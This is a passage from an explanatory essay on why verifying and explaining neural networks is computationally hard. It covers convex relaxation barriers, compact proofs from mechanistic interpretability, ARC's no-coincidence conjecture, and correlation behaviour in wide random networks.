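| 10 | 0 to 1 | −20.3 to 11.2 |

Each new layer widens the certified range by at least a third. All the ranges are correct, but the last one is useless.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of methods can't avoid this kind of slack. These methods enclose each activation function separately in a convex shape, meaning one without dents. For ReLU, the tightest such shape is the triangle, so no method in the family can do better than finding the exact extremes that the triangles allow. We found the ranges in the table this way.

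Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute this optimum for classifiers of digits and small photographs, to find how much an image could change before the classifier's answer did. The optimum improved only slightly on a faster existing method. A direct search for changes that altered the answer found them only at distances 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified one, so the true limit lies between the two.

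The theorem limits any tool that encloses activation functions one at a time, however fast its hardware, but other tools can exceed that limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) encloses a neuron more tightly by considering all of its inputs together instead of only their weighted sum. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea outperformed the best possible one-at-a-time method. The paper also notes that finding the tightest enclosure for a whole network is no easier than the original problem.

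Another way past the barrier is to split the inputs into cases. In the one-layer tent, splitting the range at x = 0 and x = 1 determines which neurons are on in each case, so each case has an exact linear formula. Removing all the slack this way for a deep sawtooth requires a separate case for every linear region, so the computation needed for an exact answer is again exponential in depth.

### Proofs shortened by understanding

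The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues also give worst-case guarantees. Using knowledge of a model's mechanism makes them require less computation than checking every input, but the accuracy they certify is lower.

If an explanation describes the mechanism well, a short proof based on it should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues therefore propose grading an explanation's faithfulness by how tight the bound is. The grade must also account for the proof's length, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding.

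"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies compounding structureless errors as a key obstacle. Suppose an explanation captures the main pattern in a layer's weights but leaves each neuron with 100 unexplained weights of 0.01 or −0.01, in no particular order. If every incoming value is 1 or −1, these leftovers typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel. A proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for a total of 1. Across three such layers in a row, the typical effect of leftovers passing through all three is about 0.001, but the proof still has to allow for 1, so the gap grows from tenfold to a thousandfold.

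Examining every leftover weight would close the gap but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which is the approach ARC takes. Their models had a single attention layer, with no MLPs or normalisation, and even for these they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about how attention carries information to the output. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a deep network.

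### Must a coincidence have an explanation?

Even estimating typical behaviour requires some structure. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is an attempt to state precisely the idea that very unlikely behaviour always has a reason that someone could write down.

The conjecture concerns random reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. A random circuit should therefore have about a thousand such inputs, and the chance that it has none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit has the property anyway, its wiring is presumably unusual in some way.

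According to the conjecture, there is a fast algorithm that checks a circuit for the property using a short piece of advice. If the circuit has the property, some advice makes the algorithm accept it, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The algorithm may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. Ruling out such errors would require short proofs that no input behaves in a certain way, and most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice, only that it exists.

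Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. Such networks must behave like random functions, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They show that very wide random networks do this exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU averages 0.399, so it meets the condition only if we subtract that average from its output.

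That small shift reverses the effect of depth. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the correlation between their activations changes as follows:

| Layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With the shifted version, each layer eventually multiplies the correlation by about 0.73, so the outputs look less related as depth grows, rather than more alike.

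The result relies on an approximation that ignores the smaller effects of finite width. For most activation functions, the width also has to grow exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, whose depth grows like the logarithm of n. The property in this version is that no input of 1s and −1s produces an output with all negative entries. They take no position on whether this version is true.

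As stated, the property doesn't seem to be rare enough. With n = 10 there are 1,024 inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of an all-negative output. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have the property. The checker would have to accept all of them, but under the conjecture it can accept only 1% of networks. This looks easy to repair by applying the property to only half of the output entries. The chance that a network has the property at n = 10 would then fall below 1 in 10¹⁴.

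If some version of the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. They argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That expectation is uncertain because training doesn't draw circuits at random.

### From the worst case to real models

A hardness theorem can rest on a single family of hard cases, such as networks that encode logic puzzles. Training may never produce such networks, just as random weights hardly ever produce a sawtooth. Stargalla and colleagues point to evidence that trained networks have fewer linear regions than they could, which might make the regions faster to count. But they also prove that counting can be hard even when there are relatively few regions.

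Some direct evidence suggests that training affects how hard a network is to verify exactly. Salman and colleagues describe an exact verifier that was fast on networks trained with a certified bound but much slower on normally trained ones. Another exact verifier could take several hours on a single example for a network of only 300 neurons.

The theorems are also about more precise answers than we may need. Counting exactly how many inputs a network accepts is #P-complete, but running it on 10,000 random inputs estimates the accepted share to within about one percentage point. Sampling fails when the share is tiny and we need to know its size. Barceló and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can estimate every such count to within a small percentage of its value, so this limit matters most for rare events.

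Trained networks may still be hard to explain. Their weights might be as uninformative as a scrambled program, in which case an explanation would need a record of the training.

Success on small networks is also weak evidence, because small cases of hard problems are often easy. With 20 yes/no inputs, we can answer any of these questions exactly by checking all of the million or so combinations, but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Stargalla and colleagues show that for networks with two or more hidden layers, the time needed to count regions must grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case, if a standard assumption about SAT is correct. Error can also grow quickly with depth, as with the triangles, whose certified range is too wide by a factor of only two after one layer but more than 31 after ten. How quickly a method's error and computation grow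 as layers are added is a better guide than success at one size.
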